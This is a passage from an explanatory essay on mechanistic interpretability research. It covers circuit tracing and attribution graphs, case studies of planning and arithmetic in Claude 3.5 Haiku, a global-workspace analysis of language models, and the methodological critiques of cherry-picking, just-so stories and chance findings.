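Sparsity of this kind may not make a large model easier to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. The paper did not yet include this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

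At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, asked a different question. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap looked at what it then adds to the residual stream:

contribution = a × w

A neuron's activation a varies with the input, but its output direction w is fixed. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist.

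They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure applies to single occasions, so a neuron's contribution could still mean different things in different contexts. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

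None of these studies implies that sparse autoencoders invented their features the way flawed microscope lenses produced globules in every tissue. Heap's noise control and the effect of stable features on GPT-2's predictions are both evidence against that. The autoencoders do shape their features, because the starting weights and dictionary size partly determine where one feature ends and the next begins. If Cammarata is right, though, the more important artifact came earlier, from the tools that made neurons look tangled and a second network look necessary. Both views of neurons could also be accurate for different models. The neurons with a median rating of 0 came from a one-layer network with 512 neurons, while those studied in 2026 came from much larger models.

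In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic still held the older view. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) described each neuron as contributing to several features, depending on the context, and named dictionary learning among the remedies. But in December, Lindsey (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026) wrote that the team had shifted much of its effort over the past year from breaking models into components to safety work with nearer-term results.

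The answer may also differ between parts of the same model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in MLP neurons, where interference would add too much noise. Templeton and colleagues had trained their autoencoders on the residual stream, so finding MLP neurons without superposition would not make that work redundant. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, made a similar forecast in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He expects researchers to read MLP neurons fairly directly, use other methods for attention layers, and study the residual stream with a relative of the sparse autoencoder that finds small groups of directions. The concept of a rabbit would then have a few dimensions instead of one, with the ears and face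 at different points in that space.

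## 2024 to 2026: the biology of a large language model

Heap's tests in 2025 showed that a network with random weights can get a good average interpretability score. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic had warned a year earlier that researchers in a young science should be wary of such numbers. Their team later published detailed case studies of Anthropic's language models and called this work biology.

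### Numbers and pictures

Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), used Anscombe's quartet, a statistics example made up of four sets of eleven points. All four have the same averages (9 for x and 7.5 for y), the same spread and the same correlation, 0.82. On a graph, the first set scatters loosely around a straight line and the second forms a smooth curve. The third is an exact line with one stray point, and the fourth is a vertical column with one point far off to the side. Someone who saw only the summary statistics would think the four sets were alike.

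Interpretability researchers don't yet agree that features are the right things to count, whereas researchers in a mature field know which summary numbers to trust and where they fail. Olah and Jermyn complained that some papers define a metric for an interesting property and measure the metric carefully, with error bars, but never establish that it tracks the property.

Their own group had made a similar mistake. The usual sparsity penalty shrinks the features' scores, so the group tried a penalty based on the tanh function instead. Because tanh levels off, a high score is penalized little more than a moderate one. The summary numbers looked very promising, but when the researchers inspected the features, they found that the numbers were misleading.

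Olah and Jermyn also thought that a young field seldom has a short list of hypotheses to choose between. A single well-chosen measurement can decide between general relativity and one rival theory, but it gives little help in finding a hypothesis that nobody has thought of. A physicist in the 1800s, for example, could not have listed the right explanation for why the Sun shines, because nobody knew about nuclear reactions.

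They proposed a different test for such discoveries, which they called the signal of structure. If a pattern is too intricate to be noise or a product of the instrument, and it has no other source, it must reflect something in the object, even if nobody understands it yet. Their examples include Hooke's cells and the weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors. They argued that such a pattern is convincing even if it was cherry-picked. Hooke's picture of cork would show something real even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them.

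The argument works only if the structure has no other source. Olah and Jermyn gave saliency maps as the exception, because a map can look richly structured when most of the structure comes from the photograph. They concluded only that this argument can't support saliency maps, not that the maps are worthless. Transformers with random weights raise the same problem, since their interpretable features may come from the text. Biologists had a harder case in the mesosome, an intricate membrane that appeared reliably in bacteria because the fixative had damaged them. The test easily rules out chance, but a researcher still has to think of every other possible source of the pattern.

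### Building a replacement model

An autoencoder lists the features that are active at one place in a model, but doesn't show how they led to the answer. Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic compared such a list to a brain scan in *The Utility of Interpretability*, a Latent Space podcast interview. In March 2025 his team published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), which describes a method for finding the connections between features. The companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues, which contains the Dallas example, used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

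The method replaces the model's MLP neurons with features from a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an autoencoder, a transcoder learns to predict what an MLP layer will output from what goes into it. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted output of that layer and every later one:

a(ℓ) = σ(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

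Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the list of feature activations there, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. The function σ sets every score below a threshold to zero. If several consecutive layers reinforce the idea of Texas, one feature can represent all of them, which keeps the diagram short. The training loss includes a sparsity penalty based on tanh, the function that had misled the group earlier.

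The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Ameisen and colleagues measured how well transcoders can replace a model's MLPs, using a smaller research model with 18 layers. To exclude easy words, they used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. With their largest transcoder, the model's top prediction for the next token matched the original's in 50% of cases.

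That is too inaccurate for studying particular answers, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output, which makes the final output match the original model's exactly. These corrections appear in the diagram as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The researchers also copy the attention patterns from the original model's run on that prompt. These patterns determine how much information each position takes from the others.

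Fixing the attention patterns, along with a rescaling step inside the model, makes the rest simple arithmetic. The influence of one feature on another is:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The input to feature t is the sum of these influences. Suppose the feature that favours the word "Austin" gets 3 from Texas features, 2 from features for naming a capital and −1 from an error node. Its input is then 4. If the activation of the Texas features doubles, the predicted input is 7.

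An attribution graph is a diagram of these influences, from the prompt's tokens to the output. About a hundred features are active at each token, so even a short prompt can have millions of connections. A pruning algorithm removes those that contribute little to the answer. It typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the behavior the graph explains, but hundreds of nodes often remain. The researchers then label each feature by reading examples of text that activate it, and group related features by hand into supernodes.

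The local replacement model matches the original model's output by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to approximating a curve near one point. A straight line can touch the curve there and still be far from it elsewhere. The researchers therefore change features in the original model and check whether it responds as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the features' labels and groups before measuring these responses.

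### From Dallas to Sacramento

The graph for the Dallas prompt has two main branches, one from Dallas to Texas and one from the word "capital" to naming a capital. Both feed into features that make the output "Austin" more likely.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features in one branch by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activation, the other branch stayed largely unchanged. If both branches had been part of a general response to questions about American geography, suppressing either one should have weakened both.

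The California features that changed the answer to "Sacramento" came from a second graph, for the same question about Oakland. It had the same form as the first, with California and Sacramento in place of Texas and Austin. The researchers also tried other replacements, and features for places that are not American states had to be activated more strongly to change the answer, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a mechanism that normally works with states.

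The direct and two-step routes from Dallas to Austin together form what biologists call a coherent feedforward loop, in which one element acts on another both directly and through an intermediate, and both paths have the same effect. This is one of the recurring wiring patterns Olah had hoped to borrow from systems biology.

### A rhyme before its line

The rhyming study surprised the researchers more. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to improvise until the last word and then choose one that rhymed and made sense.

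At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The graph suggested that the end of "grab it" had activated features for the rhyme, which had then activated the features for these two candidate words. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended naturally in "habit".

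The planned word also affected the words before it. When Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "like", they found that the "rabbit" features fed into features for comparisons. The model seemed to be working backwards from "rabbit" to a phrase that could lead to it.

They then activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, to make the model plan to end the second line with that word. It did so in 70% of cases. One poem began "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", and the model continued it with "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". The line makes sense, but ending on "green" broke the rhyme.

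Wang and Veitch found that strong interventions can succeed at many places in a network. This is less of a concern for the rhyming study, because Lindsey and colleagues tried the same intervention at each token in turn, and it changed the last word only when applied at the line break.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems investigated. The transcoder may have missed the features in the others, or Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan. The study therefore shows that the model can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does.

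### Adding up a journal's volume number

The best example of an unexpected pattern came from arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses features that work like a memorised table, including one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives an answer ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it gave the school method of carrying the 1.

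The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no visible sum, such as the citation of a 1995 article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to work out the minute at which a measurement would end.

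This comes close to Olah and Jermyn's signal of structure. The researchers had chosen the feature while studying a plain sum, and the text about journals doesn't contain the sum that the feature performs. It is hard to think of a source for the pattern outside the model, although the researchers still chose which examples to publish.

The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They could change the operation, the word or the language separately. Activating synonym features found with an English prompt made the model give a synonym in the right language each time, but the features had to be set to about four times their normal strength. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more of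 its features between languages than a smaller model did, which suggests that some of this abstraction comes with scale.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues' method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of their prompts. They called the published cases a biased sample and said that even these captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The cases show that a mechanism exists in some contexts. Critics have since strongly questioned whether such examples are enough for a science.

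Since the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. When the 18-layer model had to complete the acronym of a fictional National Digital Analytics Group after the letter N, it wrote "DAG". The word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues think it acted mainly by changing where the model attended. In the French version of the question about opposites, the step from "opposite" to "large" also seemed to go through attention, and Lindsey and colleagues presented it as a counterexample to their method. A later article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread extended the graphs to attention and confirmed some of the hypotheses that the team could not test in March 2025.

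Some of the interventions are also weaker evidence than they seem. When the researchers change a feature, they hold the model's activations at the changed values up to a chosen layer. This blocks the indirect effects that could have contradicted the graph, so effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically and only later effects can differ from it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's actual output, such as "Sacramento".

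The researchers were also cautious about using their method for safety. They thought that finding nothing wrong with a model should reduce suspicion of it only a little, because the method could easily have missed the important computation.

Despite these limits, they considered case studies the best way to judge a method, since a microscope is only as useful as the discoveries it makes possible. They wanted a tool that would suggest hypotheses nobody had thought of, because a simple probe may be enough to test a hypothesis once somebody has it. When the method worked, they said, an experienced reader of the graphs could spot the key mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two. They said they had found mechanisms they would not have guessed, but admitted that this was subjective, because they had not written down their guesses beforehand or made a blind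 comparison.

The comparison with microscopes only partly supports this research. Milne-Edwards's globules were mistaken for a discovery made possible by the microscope. Judging an instrument by its discoveries works only if somebody can tell which discoveries are real, and for that this research depends heavily on interventions. Cammarata's blind sorting of curve images in 2020 was a stricter test of whether a finding was real than most of the case studies from 2025.

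### A circuit that was already known

Anthropic released tools for making attribution graphs soon after the papers, and researchers elsewhere began to try the method. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a test of the method on a mechanism that was already understood. The company's researchers gave GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model, the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", for which any number above 11 is a sensible answer. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that certain MLP neurons in this model make earlier years less likely and later years more likely, and that the dividing line depends on the year the war began.

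Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features and traced the prompt. It found features that respond just before the larger number in a sequence, including one that recognised a later date in Roman numerals. It also found features that respond to whether a number is odd or even, which the researchers had not expected.

The features worked differently from the neurons. The most influential one favoured end years whose last two digits were above 12, and especially above 60, whatever the starting year, so it favoured 1762 even if the war began in 1790. Another feature affected the answer only if the war began between 1706 and 1714, and then it favoured end years from about 1710 to 1730.

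Part of the difference probably comes from the experiment's design, since Goodfire chose its features from one prompt with one starting year, whereas the 2023 study combined many prompts. But the transcoder may also be splitting a single comparison into special cases. Both descriptions fit the model's answer to the prompt about 1711, though only the older one describes a general rule. The result supports using the method to find relevant parts, and gives some reason to doubt whether the parts it finds are the model's own.

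Ameisen and colleagues noted that the same steps work with ordinary MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. If Cammarata is right that neurons are already legible, researchers may not need to replace them.

### Knowing when to start a new line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., October 2025) studies perception in a language model through the task of line breaking. Much of the text a language model reads has lines of a fixed width, and the model learns where to break them. If the lines are 40 characters wide and the current one has 35, the word "painting" has to go on a new line because it needs nine more characters, including its space. A person can see this at once, but the model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to infer how long each token is.

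Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the running count as a position on a curve. Several features each cover a range of counts along the curve. They compared these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

The model then has to compare the count with the width of the line. Gurnee and colleagues describe attention heads that "twist" the curves for this purpose. A simplified version on a circle shows why twisting helps. Let p(c) = (cos ωc, sin ωc) be the point for a count of c, where ω is the angle between one count and the next, and let w be the width of the line. Turning p(c) by the angle for r characters gives p(c + r), and its overlap with the point for w is:

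p(c + r) · p(w) = cos(ω(w − c − r))

The overlap is largest when exactly r characters remain. A head that turns the curve by the right amount can therefore detect that the line is nearly full. The networks that learned addition modulo 113 used angles in a similar way.

This study changed the biological style of description. Lindsey and colleagues had drawn diagrams of separate features, but here the natural thing to describe was a curve, and the features were pieces of it, much like the ten curve detectors that turned out to cover slices of a loop. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* tested openly available models on the line-breaking task and found that size alone did not determine how well a model did it. It also compared features for position in the line with automatic descriptions of them, and found cases where the descriptions failed.

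### Aliens in the press

In January 2026, MIT Technology Review reported on researchers who study language models as if they were living things. Other outlets repeated the story, including TechSpot, which wrote that researchers were starting to treat neural networks "more like alien beings than computer programs" and that a large model's parameters, printed out, would cover entire cities.

Researchers used the alien image before the press did. Olah compared a trained network to an alien organism in 2021, and Lindsey and colleagues called AI an intelligence that is "entirely alien" in some ways. But they also warned readers against taking the comparison between features and cells too literally, because a feature, unlike a cell, has no settled definition.

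### Words the model could say

In July 2026 Anthropic published a more ambitious comparison, between language models and the human mind. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain has many specialised processors that work separately and unconsciously. A thought becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, where the other processors can use it. People can then put the thought into words, hold it in mind and reason with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that language models have a set of representations with similar functions.

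Anthropic's researchers looked for them by asking what each activation disposes the model to say, either immediately or later. They measured how a small change to the activations h at a layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer at that position and every later one, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

J(ℓ) is a grid of numbers, averaged over prompts to remove effects specific to any one of them. Multiplying the activations by this grid and then applying the model's usual step for turning activations into words gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The researchers called the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a grid. J-space is their name for the small combinations of word directions that the lens picks out.

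When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" before the model answered. After they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representation of each of various concepts into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part typically made up only 6% to 7% of the variation. With swaps of equal size, swapping the inside parts brought the new answer into the model's top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside parts.

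These results are less surprising than they look. The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words, so changing those directions should change its output. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that some such link follows from how the lens is constructed. Better evidence comes from abilities that they did not build into the definition.

Researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. As the model copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". None of this appeared in the output. When they told the model to ignore a subject, the subject still appeared in the lens more often than when they had not mentioned it, much as people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

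In another experiment, the model read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, it answered "unacceptable", and the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When asked what part of speech would come next, it answered correctly, and "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions in the passage. The model used the grammar in both cases but had the name for it available only when the question required it, much as people speak grammatically without thinking of the names for the rules.

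The researchers also suppressed the J-space altogether. The model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory, called the finding a landmark in consciousness research because it offers a testable, mechanistic version of the hypothesis. They also examined how models and brains differ. Anthropic's researchers list several differences too. A transformer has no clearly separate processors, and information passes through its layers once, without the loops that are central to the theory's account of the brain. The researchers also didn't establish that ideas enter the J-space in the sudden, competitive way that the theory describes, and they take no position on whether a model has experiences. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for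 general readers, compares the J-space with the brain activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning.

The lens assigns one direction to each token, so it misses many ideas that take several tokens to express. Its readings in roughly the first third of the model are also mostly noise.

The researchers also tested a prediction of the theory. If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, training it to say something should change how it reasons even when it doesn't say it. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behavior improved in the same situations without interruption, although they had not trained that behavior directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens in those situations, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed these representations.

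## 2020 to 2026: charges of stamp collecting, just-so stories and cherry-picking

Much of the evidence for the biological framing consists of case studies, such as the one about a model that plans its rhymes. Critics make three charges against this kind of evidence and often conflate them. "Stamp collecting" means accumulating cases without producing a theory. A "just-so story" is a plausible explanation fitted to the facts afterwards. "Cherry-picking" means showing the successes and leaving out the failures. One charge can apply without the others. For example, a researcher who drew neurons at random and described each one correctly would avoid the last two charges, but might still have only a collection.

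### Physics or stamp collecting

People credit Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, with saying that all science is either physics or stamp collecting, but there is no proof that he said it. According to the quotation website Today in Science History, the earliest known version is in J. D. Bernal's *The Social Function of Science*, published in 1939, two years after Rutherford's death. Bernal reported the remark without quotation marks. The usual wording appeared in 1962 in J. B. Birks's *Rutherford at Manchester*, without a source. Bernal had worked in Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, so Rutherford may well have said something similar.

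The remark is also unfair to collectors. Chemistry World's *Mapping a spectrum of developments* notes that physicists have also had to gather large amounts of seemingly pointless data. The physicist Chad Orzel argues in an excerpt from his book *Eureka* (2014) that sciences generally begin by collecting data. Newton relied on decades of astronomical records. Darwin spent years on barnacles and pigeons before he published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Lamarck already had a theory of evolution, but Darwin had a clear mechanism and a mass of evidence that it could explain.

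Orzel's examples are all successful collections, so they can't show how often collecting succeeds. If a collection is leading to a theory, people should be able to predict entries before they find them. Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in his periodic table and in 1871 described the missing elements. A chemist found one of them, gallium, four years later. Later entries should also take less work, because the earlier ones have made them easier to understand.

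Interpretability has general explanations in some areas but not in others. Anyone who understands one curve detector in InceptionV1 mostly understands its rotated copies. For small networks that learn to combine the actions of a group, group theory supplied a list of possible solutions, and trained networks used some of them. Nobody has a comparable list for large language models.

The entries also have to be comparable. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers can describe the circuit for one behavior in terms of whole layers, transcoder features or single neurons, and that each kind of description needs its own tests. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe two peer-reviewed papers, one by Chughtai and colleagues, that gave contradictory accounts of the same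 mechanism in small networks that learn groups. A third paper found that each was partly right, but that the two teams' experimental methods made their results impossible to compare directly. The third paper is a small example of a collection turning into a theory, although it took a separate study to connect two entries.

### Spandrels

The term "just-so story" comes from Rudyard Kipling's children's tales about how animals got their features, such as the leopard's spots. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, by the evolutionary biologists Gould and Lewontin (1979), is the best-known scientific version of the complaint. It opens with St Mark's Basilica in Venice, where mosaics fill the spandrels, the tapering triangular spaces between the arches under the dome. Putting a round dome on four arches always creates such spaces, and the artists merely used them. But the mosaics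 fit so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces to hold them.

Gould and Lewontin accused many biologists of making the visitor's mistake. These biologists divided an organism into separate traits and proposed a story about why natural selection had favoured each one. If a trait seemed imperfect, they explained it as a compromise between competing demands, so the imperfection also counted as an adaptation. Almost no evidence could count against such an account. Georgia Tech's *Summary of Gould & Lewontin (1979)* lists an organism's structure, its history and the constraints on its development as other possible reasons for a trait. Gould later stressed in *The Pattern of Life's History* that the paper did not reject natural selection, only the claim that it explains everything about an organism's form.

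Researchers who label features can easily tell just-so stories too. They isolate one feature, look at the inputs that activate it most, and label it by something those inputs share, such as "detects song titles". The label suggests that training produced the feature for this purpose. But the feature may be a spandrel, a by-product of packing many features into few dimensions or of the tool that extracted it. Even if song titles activate it, the rest of the network may not use it to recognise them.

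Interpretability researchers have an advantage over the biologists Gould and Lewontin criticized, who could not rerun evolution without a particular selection pressure. A researcher who thinks a feature exists to track song titles could remove them from a small network's training data, retrain the network and see whether the feature still appears.

Another precaution, which takes less work, is to fix the test before seeing the result. Leavitt and Morcos had asked in 2020 for hypotheses that an experiment could refute, and *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applies a strict form of this to small transformers. It argues that a sceptic can't tell from a statement such as "this circuit does that" whether a researcher has found a mechanism or fitted a story to noise. If the researcher has set a numerical threshold beforehand, a claim that misses it has failed, and nobody can quietly replace it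 with a weaker one. Some of the project's most useful results came from such failures, including the finding that a popular shortcut for estimating a component's importance gave nearly the reverse of the measured effects late in training.

A favourable result is not enough to establish a mechanistic claim if it would also appear when the claim is a just-so story. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested mechanistic claims about how three open models explain themselves. In one test, copying a component's activations from another run changed the quantity of interest by 0.19, which looked like evidence that the component carried the relevant information. But a control that tested whether the effect was specific to that information gave −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to +0.022, so there was no sign of specificity.

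### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that researchers could confidently mislabel a neuron if they looked at sentences from only one collection. They fed sentences from several collections to BERT, a language model from Google, and read the ones that most strongly activated particular neurons in its last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events, and those from a collection of novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

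The researchers then checked how general the effect was. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether they were a direction's strongest examples or a random draw. The sets came from 25 neurons, 33 random directions in the activations and 29 random draws.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
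| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

The sentences that most activate a neuron clearly have something in common. But random directions produced such patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern is not evidence that a neuron is a special unit. Each neuron had about 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections of text.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. First, BERT places each collection of sentences in its own region of activation space. Second, it places similar sentences close together within each region. The ten most extreme sentences in any direction therefore tend to be neighbours. Similarly, people in the northernmost villages of Italy often speak German, and many in those of Finland speak Sámi, but neither language generally becomes more common further north. Third, some annotators found patterns far more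 readily than others.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five groups by how strongly a sentence activated a neuron, and looked for words that became steadily more or less common from group to group. By chance this would happen for 1.7% of the combinations of neuron and word. It happened for 27% in the novels and for 1.9% in all four collections at once, which is far more than chance would produce. These words were mostly common ones such as "can" and "was". They therefore recommend testing a label on several kinds of text to separate consistent meanings from local ones.

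### Fifty convincing features

A researcher doesn't need to be dishonest to collect a set of misleading examples. Suppose that 5% of meaningless features look meaningful by accident, and that a researcher surveys 1,000 features that are all meaningless:

expected number of convincing features = 1,000 × 0.05 = 50

That is enough for a long paper with an interactive gallery. In a more realistic survey, perhaps 200 of the 1,000 features are meaningful and the researcher recognises all of them. If 5% of the other 800 look meaningful by accident, that adds 40, so one in six of the 240 convincing features is false. The real rate may be higher than 5%, because the BERT annotators saw patterns in random sets of sentences more often than that.

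The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy for this problem, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here a feature would count only if the probability of a result that good arising by chance were below 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes a less strict standard remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. Both require the number of features the researcher examined, which a reader who sees only the best ten doesn't know.

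Nor can chosen examples show how often a method works. For that, a researcher has to draw cases at random and report all of them. If a method succeeds on 25 of 100 randomly drawn prompts, the estimate and its usual 95% margin are:

25% ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100) = 25% ± 8.5 points

The success rate on prompts of that kind is thus probably between about 16% and 34%. Published successes, whether ten or a thousand, would show only that the rate isn't zero. Testing four times as many random prompts would halve the margin of error. Lindsey and colleagues stated that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. That figure is more informative about the method's reliability than their examples are, but its margin of error depends on how they drew the prompts.

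The formula also assumes that the researcher decided on 100 prompts beforehand. Many keep an eye on the results and stop when these look good, which makes the margin too narrow. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes margins that stay valid however often the researcher looks. The simplest one after n tests is:

margin = √(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

Here δ is the accepted risk of error, usually 0.05. After 100 tests the margin is 26 points, three times the ordinary margin. In Asiaee's experiments, a more refined version reached the same certainty with 10 to 30 times less testing. Some apparent differences between interpretability methods had no statistical support when the method was applied to circuits in GPT-2 Small.

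### A dead salmon

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and his colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotional situations to a statistically significant degree, because it tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests.

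Méloux and colleagues named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after the story. In place of the salmon, they used a version of BERT with random weights, and found features that correlated with whether a film review was favourable. Correcting for the number of tests removes that result. A probe also predicted sentiment from the random network well above chance, which is harder to dismiss.

They therefore propose to compare a trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. The researcher applies the same method to B networks with random weights and computes:

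p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. When Méloux and colleagues tested for sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer could be distinguished from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers could be distinguished from them. The other layers also contain the information, but much of it is already in the input, as it was for Heap and colleagues' random transformers.

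Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that swapping part of a model's activations can change its answer by triggering a pathway that normally does nothing. They called this an interpretability illusion and proposed a definition of it. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under that definition.

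### Two explanations that both fit

Méloux and colleagues consider chance an easier problem than the fact that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. In their example, the input X is 0 or 1, two neurons A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. One researcher switches off B, sees that the output is still correct and concludes that the circuit consists of A. Another switches off A and concludes that it consists of B. More data won't settle the matter, and neither will preferring the smallest circuit, because the two are the same size.

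A different intervention separates the candidate explanations. If somebody sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but an explanation that contains only B predicts 0. The same experiment on B rules out the explanation that contains only A, so only the circuit with both neurons remains. In a large network, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates.

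Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much explanations of a real model can differ, using GPT-2 Small and the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Finding a circuit involves choices, such as how to switch a component off and how to score the result. Mahale combined settings that other researchers had published for seven such choices. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behavior arises and how widely it is spread.

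Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, which came from 41% of the combinations, placed the behavior in the early layers. The next most common, from 28%, placed it in the late layers. Mahale had fixed the analysis beforehand and set 20% disagreement as the limit. When the circuits were of equal size, the disagreement was 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the method does find something. The study covers one small model and one task, but an analyst who wanted a circuit in the late layers could have got one with respectable settings, and a random sample of prompts would not have revealed the choice.

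The remedies therefore don't work equally well against every charge.

| Charge | Random sampling | Null models, such as random networks | Predictions fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamp collecting | Makes the collection representative but doesn't connect its entries | Remove worthless entries but don't connect the others | Help if they concern networks or features that nobody has examined yet |
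| Just-so stories | Exposes a label that fits only the strongest examples | Expose explanations that random networks would also yield, but can't choose between two that both fit | Answer the charge directly, but only for the consequences that somebody tests |
| Cherry-picking | Answers the charge directly if researchers report every case they drew | Help only if researchers count everything they looked at | Stop researchers from dropping failures, but not from choosing easy tests |

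### When one case is enough

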